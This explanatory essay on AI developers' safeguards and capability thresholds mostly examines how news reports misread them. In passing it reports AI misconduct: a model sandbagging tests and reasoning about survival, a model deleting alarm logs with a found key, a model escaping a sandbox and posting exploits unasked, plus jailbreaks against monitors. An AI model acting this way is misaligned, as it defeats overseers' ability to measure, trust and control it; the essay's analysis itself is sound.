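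OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as writing malicious software, while still helping with legitimate security work. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower monitor judges how dangerous they are. OpenAI sends some high-risk traffic to a less capable model (GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*) and tells the user. It also tracks suspicious activity on each account and can restrict or ban the user. People who often do high-risk but legitimate work can keep full access by proving their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

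The monitor's published scores are modest, partly because OpenAI tested it on deliberately difficult examples. It caught 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers. Most of its alarms were false, since only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content and accept more false alarms. That makes rerouting a sensible response, because a developer whose harmless request sets off the monitor still gets an answer from a weaker model.

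Determined testers got past the monitor. In 1,375 hours they found six jailbreaks that worked on all six test prompts and another 14 that worked on at least four. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that such jailbreaks would remain hard to find, that anyone using one would still face detection and account bans, and that it could fix any that became public. Its argument is much the same as Anthropic's but relies more on catching users afterwards.

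### Matching safeguards to findings

The table compares these measures with four findings that a news story might give as the reason for them. The last row covers a newer kind of measure, in which a company monitors what its models do when its staff use them.

| Safeguard | Help with biological weapons | Theft of the weights | Blackmail by the model | Escape from a test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
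| ASL-3 classifiers on Opus 4 | Make sustained help much harder to get | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| ASL-3 security | Makes it harder to get a copy without filters | Makes it much harder | No effect | May stop the model copying out its weights, but not other escapes |
| OpenAI's cyber monitors, rerouting and vetted access | No effect; OpenAI has separate biology safeguards | No effect | No effect | Little effect, since they are aimed at what users do |
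| Monitoring of models inside the company | Little effect on outside users | May reveal a theft that involves the model | May reveal it afterwards | May reveal it afterwards |

A company worried about blackmail would more plausibly train the model further, restrict its access to email, or require a person to approve its messages. The ASL-3 measures include none of these. Anthropic studied the danger of Opus 4's own misconduct separately, in a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) that assessed the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions. The company described that report as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy because the model had not crossed the threshold that would have required such a report.

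The escape column needs more care because people use "escape" for two different events. In one, a model copies its weights to an outside computer, so it has to get them past the cap on outgoing data. In the other, a model gets onto the internet from a sealed test machine. Its weights stay where they are, so the cap does not prevent this.

Lists of blocked topics can mislead too. Anthropic aims to block several uses of Fable 5, including escapes from virtual machines and containers, which isolate programs from one another. This refers to users who ask for help with such escapes. Anthropic treats unprompted attempts by models as an alignment issue, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than its predecessor to reach outside its test environment when given an impossible task.

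Exemptions also suggest that the filters are meant to stop malicious users. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifted its cybersecurity filters for a small group of vetted defenders. Anthropic also exempted some vetted customers from the ASL-3 classifiers, and OpenAI's trusted access works on the same principle. Checking a customer's identity helps guard against malicious users but doesn't change the model's tendencies, so these exemptions would make little sense if the filters were there to restrain a misbehaving model.

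GPT-5.3-Codex is a good case to practice on because its system card contains at least two findings that could have produced a frightening headline. Apollo Research found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on test questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival". Rerouting suspicious users to GPT-5.2 would not change this behavior, so the behavior is a poor explanation for the new safeguards.

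In the other case, the model was carrying out a simulated network attack and set off too many alarms to finish. It found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. This sounds like misbehaviour, and OpenAI had not intended that route. But covering one's tracks is also a skill that a human attacker would want from the model, and the cyber safeguards are meant to keep such skills from attackers. The finding passes the test. It still was not the trigger, which OpenAI says was the model's results across three sets of cybersecurity tests. (OpenAI closed the loophole, and the model then failed that exercise.)

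The test is better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them, because a safeguard may well help with a problem that played no part in the decision to introduce it.

### When a safeguard covers both capability and conduct

The test works best on safeguards aimed at outside users, and developers are adding more safeguards of other kinds. By February 2026 OpenAI had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex models for about five months for signs of misconduct by the models. OpenAI explained that strong hacking ability could allow a model to succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research, although it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was inclined to do either. Because a capability prompted the monitoring, a reporter could accurately write that OpenAI was watching its models for misconduct, but not that it had caught GPT-5.3-Codex trying to escape.

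This monitoring also examined the model's work only after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring could not prevent harm or stop a model from undermining other safeguards. It was more useful as evidence of how the model tended to behave than as a safeguard.

The controls that OpenAI placed on Astra in August 2026, which included isolated test environments and monitoring whenever Astra was used as an agent, also work against both dangerous capabilities and bad conduct. Such safeguards fit almost any alarming finding, so the fit is weak evidence of why the developer adopted them. Better evidence is the threat the developer named, what its tests had established when it made the decision, and whether the measures were in place before the alarming finding.

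## Telling a confirmed threshold from a precaution

OpenAI activated its High cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as a precaution. It wrote in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out. On X, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits 'high'". The safeguards are the same whether the threshold is confirmed or only possible, but anyone who takes the precaution for a finding will believe OpenAI had shown that its model could automate serious cyberattacks, when it only thought this possible.

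### From "below" to "reached"

Developers' statements about a threshold range from a clear no to a clear yes, with three positions in between.

| What the developer says | What it claims about the model | What it takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | The model lacks the dangerous ability | No extra safeguards for this danger, but new tests when its models improve significantly |
| Approaching the threshold | The model lacks the ability, but it or a successor may soon have it | Further tests and early work on safeguards |
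| Cannot rule it out | The evidence does not settle the matter | A decision about how to treat the model in the meantime |
| Treated as having reached it | Usually only that the developer cannot rule the ability out | The same safeguards as for a model that has reached it |
| Judged to have reached it | The model has the ability | Those safeguards, for as long as the judgement stands |

Saying that a model is "approaching" a threshold commits a developer to the least. Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, but it can release a model without them if the model is only close. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, published on 18 December 2025, rated GPT-5.2-Codex "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and predicted that models would reach High soon. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex seven weeks later.

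OpenAI's framework sets "indicative thresholds", test scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. After seeing the results, the Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" into slower evidence such as laboratory studies. The framework does not list "cannot rule out" as an outcome, but the list is not exhaustive, and in practice OpenAI has dealt with doubt by "treating" a model as High. That brings the usual High safeguards, although a watchdog group later complained that OpenAI had not applied all of them to GPT-5.3-Codex. The duties for the Critical level begin as soon as OpenAI expects a model to reach it.

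Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a safety margin for the limits of the company's tests and threat models. If the company still cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. Anthropic likewise applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its capability threshold for biological weapons.

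### The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced flaws, automating an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill.

In capture-the-flag challenges, the model must break into a program or system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI used only professional-level challenges. CVE-Bench tests whether the model can find real flaws in web applications without seeing the source code. Cyber Range has 15 simulated networks where the model must plan and carry out a whole attack. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

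GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's passing mark on all three tests, but most of its improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was on Cyber Range, where it passed 12 scenarios and the older model passed eight. In one of them, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how the program functioned and break in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. The two models tied on the capture-the-flag challenges, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench, which tests consistency. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so if it tested both models the same way, the gap was about three attempts out of 102.

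OpenAI called success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted routes. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, which matter less to an attacker than flaws in operating systems. The Cyber Range networks have no defenders, and they lack the clutter of a real network, so the right route is easier to find.

Outside testing produced less dramatic results. Irregular, an AI security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of its network attack challenges, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2-Thinking, an older general-purpose model, solved all of them and did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex at finding flaws and evading detection. Irregular ran the models with different software, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and execute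 a multistage attack under realistic constraints.

"Cannot rule out" is a fair summary. OpenAI could no longer rule out High on the grounds it had used for earlier models, which had each fallen short on at least one test, but it had not shown that the new model could attack well-defended targets by itself. The same system card ruled out High for AI self-improvement, where the model scored about the same as its predecessors or slightly worse. "High" therefore applied to only some of the model's abilities, and OpenAI was more confident about some of these judgments than others.

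### How the uncertainty disappeared

In its launch post, OpenAI left open whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, quoted the company's statement that it lacked "definitive evidence" and was taking "a precautionary approach". The system card described the model as the first launch OpenAI was "treating as" High. But Altman, in a post on X, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework". His wording differs by little more than a verb, but it presents a decision about safeguards as a fact about the model.

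Goldman reported both versions for Fortune and explained the firmer one. She wrote that the restrictions reflected "OpenAI’s view that the model has crossed a new cybersecurity risk threshold", and later that OpenAI believed the model could meaningfully enable real-world harm. Fortune made a stronger claim in the headline, that the model "raises unprecedented cybersecurity risks". The next day, Fortune added more about OpenAI's risk levels to the article but kept the sentence about crossing a threshold.

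The press does not deserve all the blame for this. A reporter who hears a company's chief executive say that a model "hits" a level has good reason to write that it crossed one. "Unprecedented" also has some basis, since OpenAI called the model its most capable in cybersecurity and had never before applied this classification in that field.

The headline also changed the subject from capability to risk. High describes what a model can do without safeguards, whereas the risk to the public also depends on how well the safeguards work. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* made a similar change two months earlier. The article quotes OpenAI as planning "as though each new model could reach" High capability, but its headline changed "could reach" to "likely pose" and "capability" to "risk".

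OpenAI had followed the same sequence for biology in 2025. In June, it warned that its models were nearing High and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July, it released ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, also as a precaution. Axios later wrote that the model "did indeed rate 'high'", which sounds like a test result. In February 2026, OpenAI still wrote that it was "treating" GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, and the test results it published were mixed. Every model it compared scored below the median expert (42%) on questions about fixing problems in common laboratory procedures, but above the median expert (22.1%) on virology questions with images.

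### Google DeepMind's early-warning levels

For each Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind sets a lower "alert threshold" so that it has warning before a model reaches the critical level. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the two a "safety buffer". If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the progress the company expects between tests.

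A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer examination and a response plan, which usually includes more safeguards. But if Google DeepMind concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to reset the alert.

Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cybersecurity alert in 2025, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each time, Google DeepMind found that the model was below the critical level. It ran extra tests on a smaller model for the same reason, and the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that this model was also below the level. The company still kept cybersecurity safeguards in place for the larger models.

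Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has also had a Tracked Capability Level in some areas, for dangers that are significant but less than severe. A model at this level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, that assessment must also draw on a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) separately assesses the model against the tracked and critical levels for CBRN and for loss of control, but only against the critical level for cybersecurity. A news story that a Gemini model has "reached a safety level" could refer to an alert threshold, a tracked level or a critical level. Only a critical level means that Google DeepMind thinks the model could pose a severe risk without safeguards.

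The labels are also hard to compare between companies. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of cybersecurity tests and none of 13 in a newer set. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's three tests but solved none of Irregular's hardest scenarios, and OpenAI treated it as High. The companies define their thresholds differently and used different tests, so both may have been right. But the pattern of evidence was similar, and a reader who saw just the labels would think that only OpenAI had found something dangerous.

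### Why it gets harder to say no

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the high-school and college challenges it once used. Google DeepMind retired several older cybersecurity tests because they added little to the results of its main test.

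When a model passes a test, its developer loses one reason to say the model is below the threshold, but the result doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. Proof would require a test much closer to the real danger, such as an attack on a well-defended network whose staff are trying to stop it, or a trial in which amateurs attempt laboratory work with the model's help. Such trials are slow and expensive, and developers release new models every few months, so a developer can easily spend a long time unable to confirm the ability or rule it out.

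Cautious testing practices, though sensible, also make it harder to declare a model safely below a threshold. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because outsiders may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. When it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that they do not hide what the model can do.

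### Acting on a small probability

A developer in this position can still make a sensible decision. Let C be the cost of safeguards, and let H be the average harm, in the same units, from leaving a model over the threshold unprotected. This average already allows for the many such models that might do no harm. If the probability that the model is over the threshold is p, the expected harm from leaving it unprotected is p × H. Safeguards are therefore worth having when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/H.

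In an invented example, safeguards cost $50 million and an unprotected dangerous model would cause $1 billion in harm on average, such as from a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The cost of safeguards divided by the expected harm (C/H) is then 5%, so the developer should activate safeguards if there is a 10% probability that the model is dangerous.

Now suppose the developer has ten models, each with a 10% chance of being over the threshold. Protecting them all would cost $500 million. Protecting none would cost $1 billion on average, because it could expect one to be dangerous. The developer therefore saves $500 million on average by protecting them all, even though about nine of the ten are below the threshold. A headline announcing that a protected model had crossed the threshold would be wrong about nine times in ten.

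This assumes that the safeguards work perfectly. If they prevented only half the harm, the developer in this example would just break even, and it would need a probability above 10% to justify them. The result also depends on H, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. OpenAI published no probability for GPT-5.3-Codex, so outsiders cannot tell whether it acted on a probability of 10% or 60%.

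Better evidence can change the decision later. Imagine a further test that 80% of models over the threshold pass, along with 10% of those below it. Out of 1,000 models that each start with a 10% chance, 100 are over the threshold and 900 are below:

- **If a model fails:** 20 dangerous models and 810 others fail, so the probability falls to 20 in 830, or 2.4%. That is under the 5% line, and the developer can lift the precaution.
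- **If a model passes:** 80 dangerous models and 90 others pass, so the probability rises to 80 in 170, or 47%. The developer should keep the safeguards, but the model is still slightly more likely to be below the threshold than over it.

So even a good test may only give a developer more reason to say it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold. Sometimes the evidence settles the question. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, then later confirmed that it had. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for CBRN, but concluded after more analysis that it had not.

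Developers may keep safeguards in place after the doubt that prompted them has gone. Gemini 3 Pro, the next major model, did not even reach the CBRN alert threshold, but Google DeepMind kept its safeguards on as a precaution. The result was lower partly because the company had revised its framework between the two models to focus on likely real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro improved on some of the biology tests, so the lower result does not necessarily mean that it was less capable.

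### Whether "cannot rule out" commits a developer to anything

A sceptic could say that this phrase is too convenient for developers, because it lets them get credit for caution without admitting that they have built something dangerous, and no later discovery can prove them wrong. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards are adequate, so its framework "isn’t much of a commitment".

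OpenAI's record gives this some support. From July 2025, OpenAI said it was "treating" models as High in biology. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, the system card for a model released in May 2026, used the same word for biology and cybersecurity. By August, OpenAI was describing its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". That sounds like a finding, but OpenAI did not explain in the announcement what had resolved the earlier doubt.

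The commitment concerns what the developer does. OpenAI must apply the same safeguards to a model it treats as High as to one it has proved to be High, so being unsure doesn't exempt the company. Requiring proof first would be worse, because the most convincing proof of a dangerous ability is often that someone has used it.

I find this reply convincing about the decision to act, but it does not excuse a company for leaving the question open indefinitely. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines eight public documents from four developers, a safety claim is better documented when an outsider can follow the path from the tests to the threshold, the safeguards and the release. OpenAI did fairly well by that standard with GPT-5.3-Codex, publishing its tests' weaknesses and Irregular's unflattering results along with its conclusion. It would have committed itself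 further by naming the result that would confirm or rule out High and setting a deadline for reassessing.

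## Telling a framework's requirement from a company's choice

Anthropic had no proof that Claude Opus 4 could help amateurs make biological weapons, but its policy left it little choice but to add safeguards. In April 2026, the company had strong evidence that Claude Mythos Preview could do serious damage if misused, and it kept the model from the general public even though its policy did not require that.

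A framework can require a safeguard as a precaution, and a company can also adopt a well-founded restriction that no framework requires. Outsiders can look up the threshold behind a required step and work out what would have to change before the company could lift it. For a voluntary step, they have only the company's explanation, and the company can change its mind.

### Why Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview

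Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that more than 40 organisations would use it to check and secure their own code and open-source systems. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, joined a programme called Project Glasswing.

In the system card, Anthropic explained that the model could find zero-days with very little human guidance and often turn them into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack a system). Both defenders and attackers want that ability, and Anthropic gave the model to defenders first.

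Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. ForkLog's *Anthropic Restricts Public Access to AI Model Mythos After “Laboratory Escape”* reports that the model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that five million automated tests had missed. The model took full control of a machine by combining several flaws in the Linux kernel, which most of the world's servers run on.

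The system card compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in real software from a general description, Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time and Opus 4.6 67%. The difference was clearer when the models had to write exploits. Anthropic gave them crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and asked them to use the crashes to run their own code. Mythos Preview could exploit four bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. Anthropic had left out some of the browser's defences, so this was easier than breaking into an ordinary copy of Firefox.

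Outside testers also found limits. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours, but their simulations lacked many of a real network's defences. The model failed on a simulation of industrial systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs.

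The restriction is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave. The company monitored what its partners did with the model but did not use its cybersecurity classifiers to block them, because the partners needed the skills that the classifiers restrict. Its choice of partners was therefore the main safeguard against misuse of those skills.

### What the policy required

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Mythos Preview was the first model with a system card under the policy's third version. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, has four thresholds, and Anthropic reported a finding on each.

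| Threshold | Finding on Mythos Preview | Anthropic's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Hard to be confident whether the model passes it | Very low but not negligible, given the safeguards |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Not passed | Low, with substantial uncertainty, even on general release |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Applies, as it did to some earlier models | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
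| Automated research | Not passed, with less confidence than for any earlier model | Little changed since the last Risk Report |

None of these findings required withholding the model from the public, and the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led to the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with these skills might well have reached High in cybersecurity, but that rating would not have required limiting the release to selected partners.

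Anthropic's policy was the reason for other protections on the same model. The system card lists the safeguards the company applied under the policy: classifiers against help with known chemical and biological weapons, and controls on who could be exempt from those classifiers. A reporter could accurately write that the policy led to the weapons classifiers on Mythos Preview, but not that it led to the limited release.

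The policy also required some paperwork. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. (Critics dispute whether it did so on time.)

### The escape test

In the best-known episode in the system card, an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a sandbox during a test. Anthropic had given it control of a secured computer that was supposed to reach only a few approved services. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and message the researcher running the test. The model built a multi-step exploit to gain broad internet access, then emailed the researcher. It also posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

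The breakout was mainly evidence of a capability, since the model was following instructions, while the unrequested posts were an incident. Anthropic found both concerning, but it explained that the secured computer was separate from the machines that ran the model and held its weights. The model did not show that it could reach the company's internal systems or its own weights, which it would have needed to operate independently of Anthropic.

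Anthropic thought that its best-aligned model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and watch it less closely. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice by taking them on harder climbs. The company adjusted the training several times with misconduct in mind, and did not see any as severe in the final version as in earlier ones. It judged that the model's benefits justified the remaining risk from its behaviour, but urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to undo.

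Limiting the release could not have prevented the escape, since the early version was already in use inside Anthropic, but it does reduce the number of places where the model might act recklessly. Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills, so concern about recklessness may have been a smaller reason. But Anthropic did not say so, and it already knew about the test when it gave the model to dozens of outside organisations.

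### How reporters explained the decision

The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) continues "so the company won’t release it". The article omits that a user had told the model to escape, so the escape appears unprompted.

It also misuses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presenting it as a comment on "what the incident implies". Amodei was talking about the hacking skills of AI models in general: the dangers of "getting this wrong" and the chance of a safer internet than existed "before the advent of AI-powered cyber capabilities". He mentions no sandbox, test or escape. The article then quotes a second remark, that more powerful models will come "from us and from others". Axios says this remark comes from a video Anthropic released with the announcement, and uses it to support the point that other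 companies would soon have similar models.

The Next Web's headline favoured the wrong explanation, but the article also reported the actual reason. Its second paragraph explains that Anthropic considered the model's capabilities too significant for a public release, and a later passage describes Project Glasswing as a way to keep an offensive tool out of the wrong hands.

ForkLog used "after" in its headline, as The Decoder had done with the blackmail story a year earlier. The article itself is much better, because it gives "significant security risks" as the reason for the restriction and says that the model's goal in the test was to escape. The headline was likely to mislead only people who read no further.

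Axios put hacking in its headline and did not mention the escape. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* also led with cybersecurity. Axios also reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. He said it had been trying the model out internally and with an even smaller group, and "the feedback was overwhelmingly clear". Anthropic therefore did not cancel a planned launch, whatever its reasons for limiting access.

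### Two readings of the footnote

If a company restricts a model it considers too dangerous for the public but says its main safety policy did not require the restriction, people will reasonably ask what the policy is for. Some critics concluded from the footnote that the framework no longer restrains releases. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the February 2026 rewrite and argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

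Others saw a company doing more than its policy required. A policy on catastrophic risks can't list every danger, and a developer that notices one outside the list should still act on it. Version 3.1 supports this reading, because in it Anthropic reserves the right to hold back models in circumstances its commitments don't cover. In its notes on the update, Anthropic says it remains free to pause development "even if not required by the RSP". It published this clarification five days before it announced Mythos Preview. The timing looks convenient, but Anthropic says it had the same freedom under version 3.0 and clarified the wording after comments from readers.

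The older policy, version 2.2, would probably have permitted a general release of Mythos Preview too, which weakens the charge that the February rewrite let the model through. Like the rewrite, version 2.2 had no cyberattack threshold. For a model past a weapons threshold, it required only that Anthropic have the ASL-3 safeguards ready, and Anthropic considers the weapons safeguards on Mythos Preview at least as strong.

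The critics are on firmer ground about releases in general. In version 3.1, Anthropic commits to delaying a model only if it is "highly capable", which means that it has crossed the automated research threshold, and only in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
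- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Mythos Preview had not crossed the research threshold, so neither commitment applied. Even if the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have struggled to show that it was far enough ahead of other companies. Graham expected them to match the model's capabilities within six to 18 months, and Axios reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model.

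In all other cases, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which allows a pause but doesn't require one. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, with its weapons safeguards in place and its risk analysis published, it would have been hard to show that the company had broken its policy.

The weapons filters did come from the policy, so the footnote is better evidence of a gap in the policy's list of dangers than of a policy that restrains nothing. But the public's protection from the model's hacking skills depended on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders. Because nobody required the restriction, sceptics could more easily call it marketing.

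### The training delay of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes several "voluntary and unilateral" steps that Anthropic had taken. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the most prominent one. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It mainly wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay, and that the company was acting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

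Amodei's denial covered an incident and the suspicion of one, but he did not say that Anthropic was unworried about safety. The Associated Press headline, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), is therefore defensible, though it may leave people thinking that something had happened. The story itself rules out a specific security incident "or concern", which goes slightly further than Amodei did. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) keeps closer to his wording and describes the step as proactive.

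Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, opened with AI models that had broken out of their sandboxes and Claude Mythos 5 uploading a malicious package to a public software library, then turned to the delay. The article never claims that the incidents caused the delay, but its opening summary omits Amodei's denial, and many readers will infer the connection. They would have had a precedent, because Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had reported on 1 September that an earlier pause did follow incidents.

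It is harder to tell whether the framework required this delay than it was with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had disclosed on 10 November that it had met its automated research threshold, on which its commitments to delay depend. At that threshold, the policy also recommends much stronger security and better evidence of alignment, the two things Amodei wanted time to improve. The current version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A reader could reasonably suspect that the policy forced the delay.

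Amodei's essay, however, suggests that the framework did not require the delay. He called the steps voluntary and wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic could hardly have had the clear evidence of a lead that version 3.1 required. He also did not claim that Anthropic's competitors had contained their risks. The safest description is that Anthropic chose to delay training about three weeks after disclosing that it had met a threshold at which its policy recommends better security.

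Outsiders also have little evidence to check the delay against. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the next stage of training anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would damage trust in the company for little gain, or that an employee would expose it. Amodei named the areas Anthropic wanted to improve, but the passage includes no measure of when they will be good enough. According to Lotz, Amodei said the company would postpone training further if necessary.

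### Signs of a required step

A reader can first check whether the version of the framework in effect on the day of the decision lists the danger. If it does, the reader can then check whether the company had promised to take the step. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy distinguishes measures the company will take from roadmap goals, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments", and from recommendations for the whole industry, so a measure may appear in the policy without being compulsory.

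A company's wording often shows whether a step was required or chosen. Anthropic "elected to restrict access" to Mythos Preview, and it undertook the training delay "proactively". A required step usually comes with a named threshold and a finding about it, even if the finding is only that the company can't rule out that the threshold has been met. It also has a condition for ending.

| Step | Is the danger on the framework's list? | What would end the step | Required or chosen |
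|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Evidence that the model is safely below the threshold | In effect required, though precautionary |
| High cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | A finding that the model is below High | Required once OpenAI treated the model as High |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | No | Nothing stated in the policy | Chosen |
| Training delay of November 2026 | Partly, since the policy recommends better security and alignment at a threshold already met | Anthropic's judgement that both are good enough | Chosen, according to Amodei |

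These signs only help determine whether the framework required a step. Anthropic's footnote ruled out one policy as the source of the decision on Mythos Preview, but a company may also have duties under laws or contracts. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's hands are sometimes forced "in ways that are not obvious". A company's statement that its step was voluntary is good evidence, but calling the step voluntary also makes the company look better.

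A company can drop a safeguard it chose to add more easily than one its framework requires, because fewer people have to agree and there is less to explain. To drop a required safeguard, the company must find that the model no longer needs it or change the framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic then publishes the new version with a record of what changed. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and about once a year an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures.

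Few of these checks apply to a step the company chose to take. If a Risk Report describes the measure, Anthropic must keep to it or report any noteworthy change. Otherwise, it can simply announce something new.

Anthropic has already widened access to models of this kind without adding a cyberattack threshold to its policy. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with cybersecurity filters and gave trusted partners Mythos 5 without them. On 6 October, Anthropic (2026) announced three tiers of access for qualified security professionals and moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of them. Widening access may have been sensible, since a restriction meant to give defenders a head start should not last forever, but the company itself decided when the head start had been long enough.

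The frameworks are largely voluntary too, which limits the contrast. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Still, anyone can compare the old and new texts and see what the company gave up. Amodei hopes to "formalize" Anthropic's voluntary steps over time, including an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. If Anthropic wrote that wait into its policy, it would need its board's approval to remove it.

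## Separating a threshold decision from an incident at the same company

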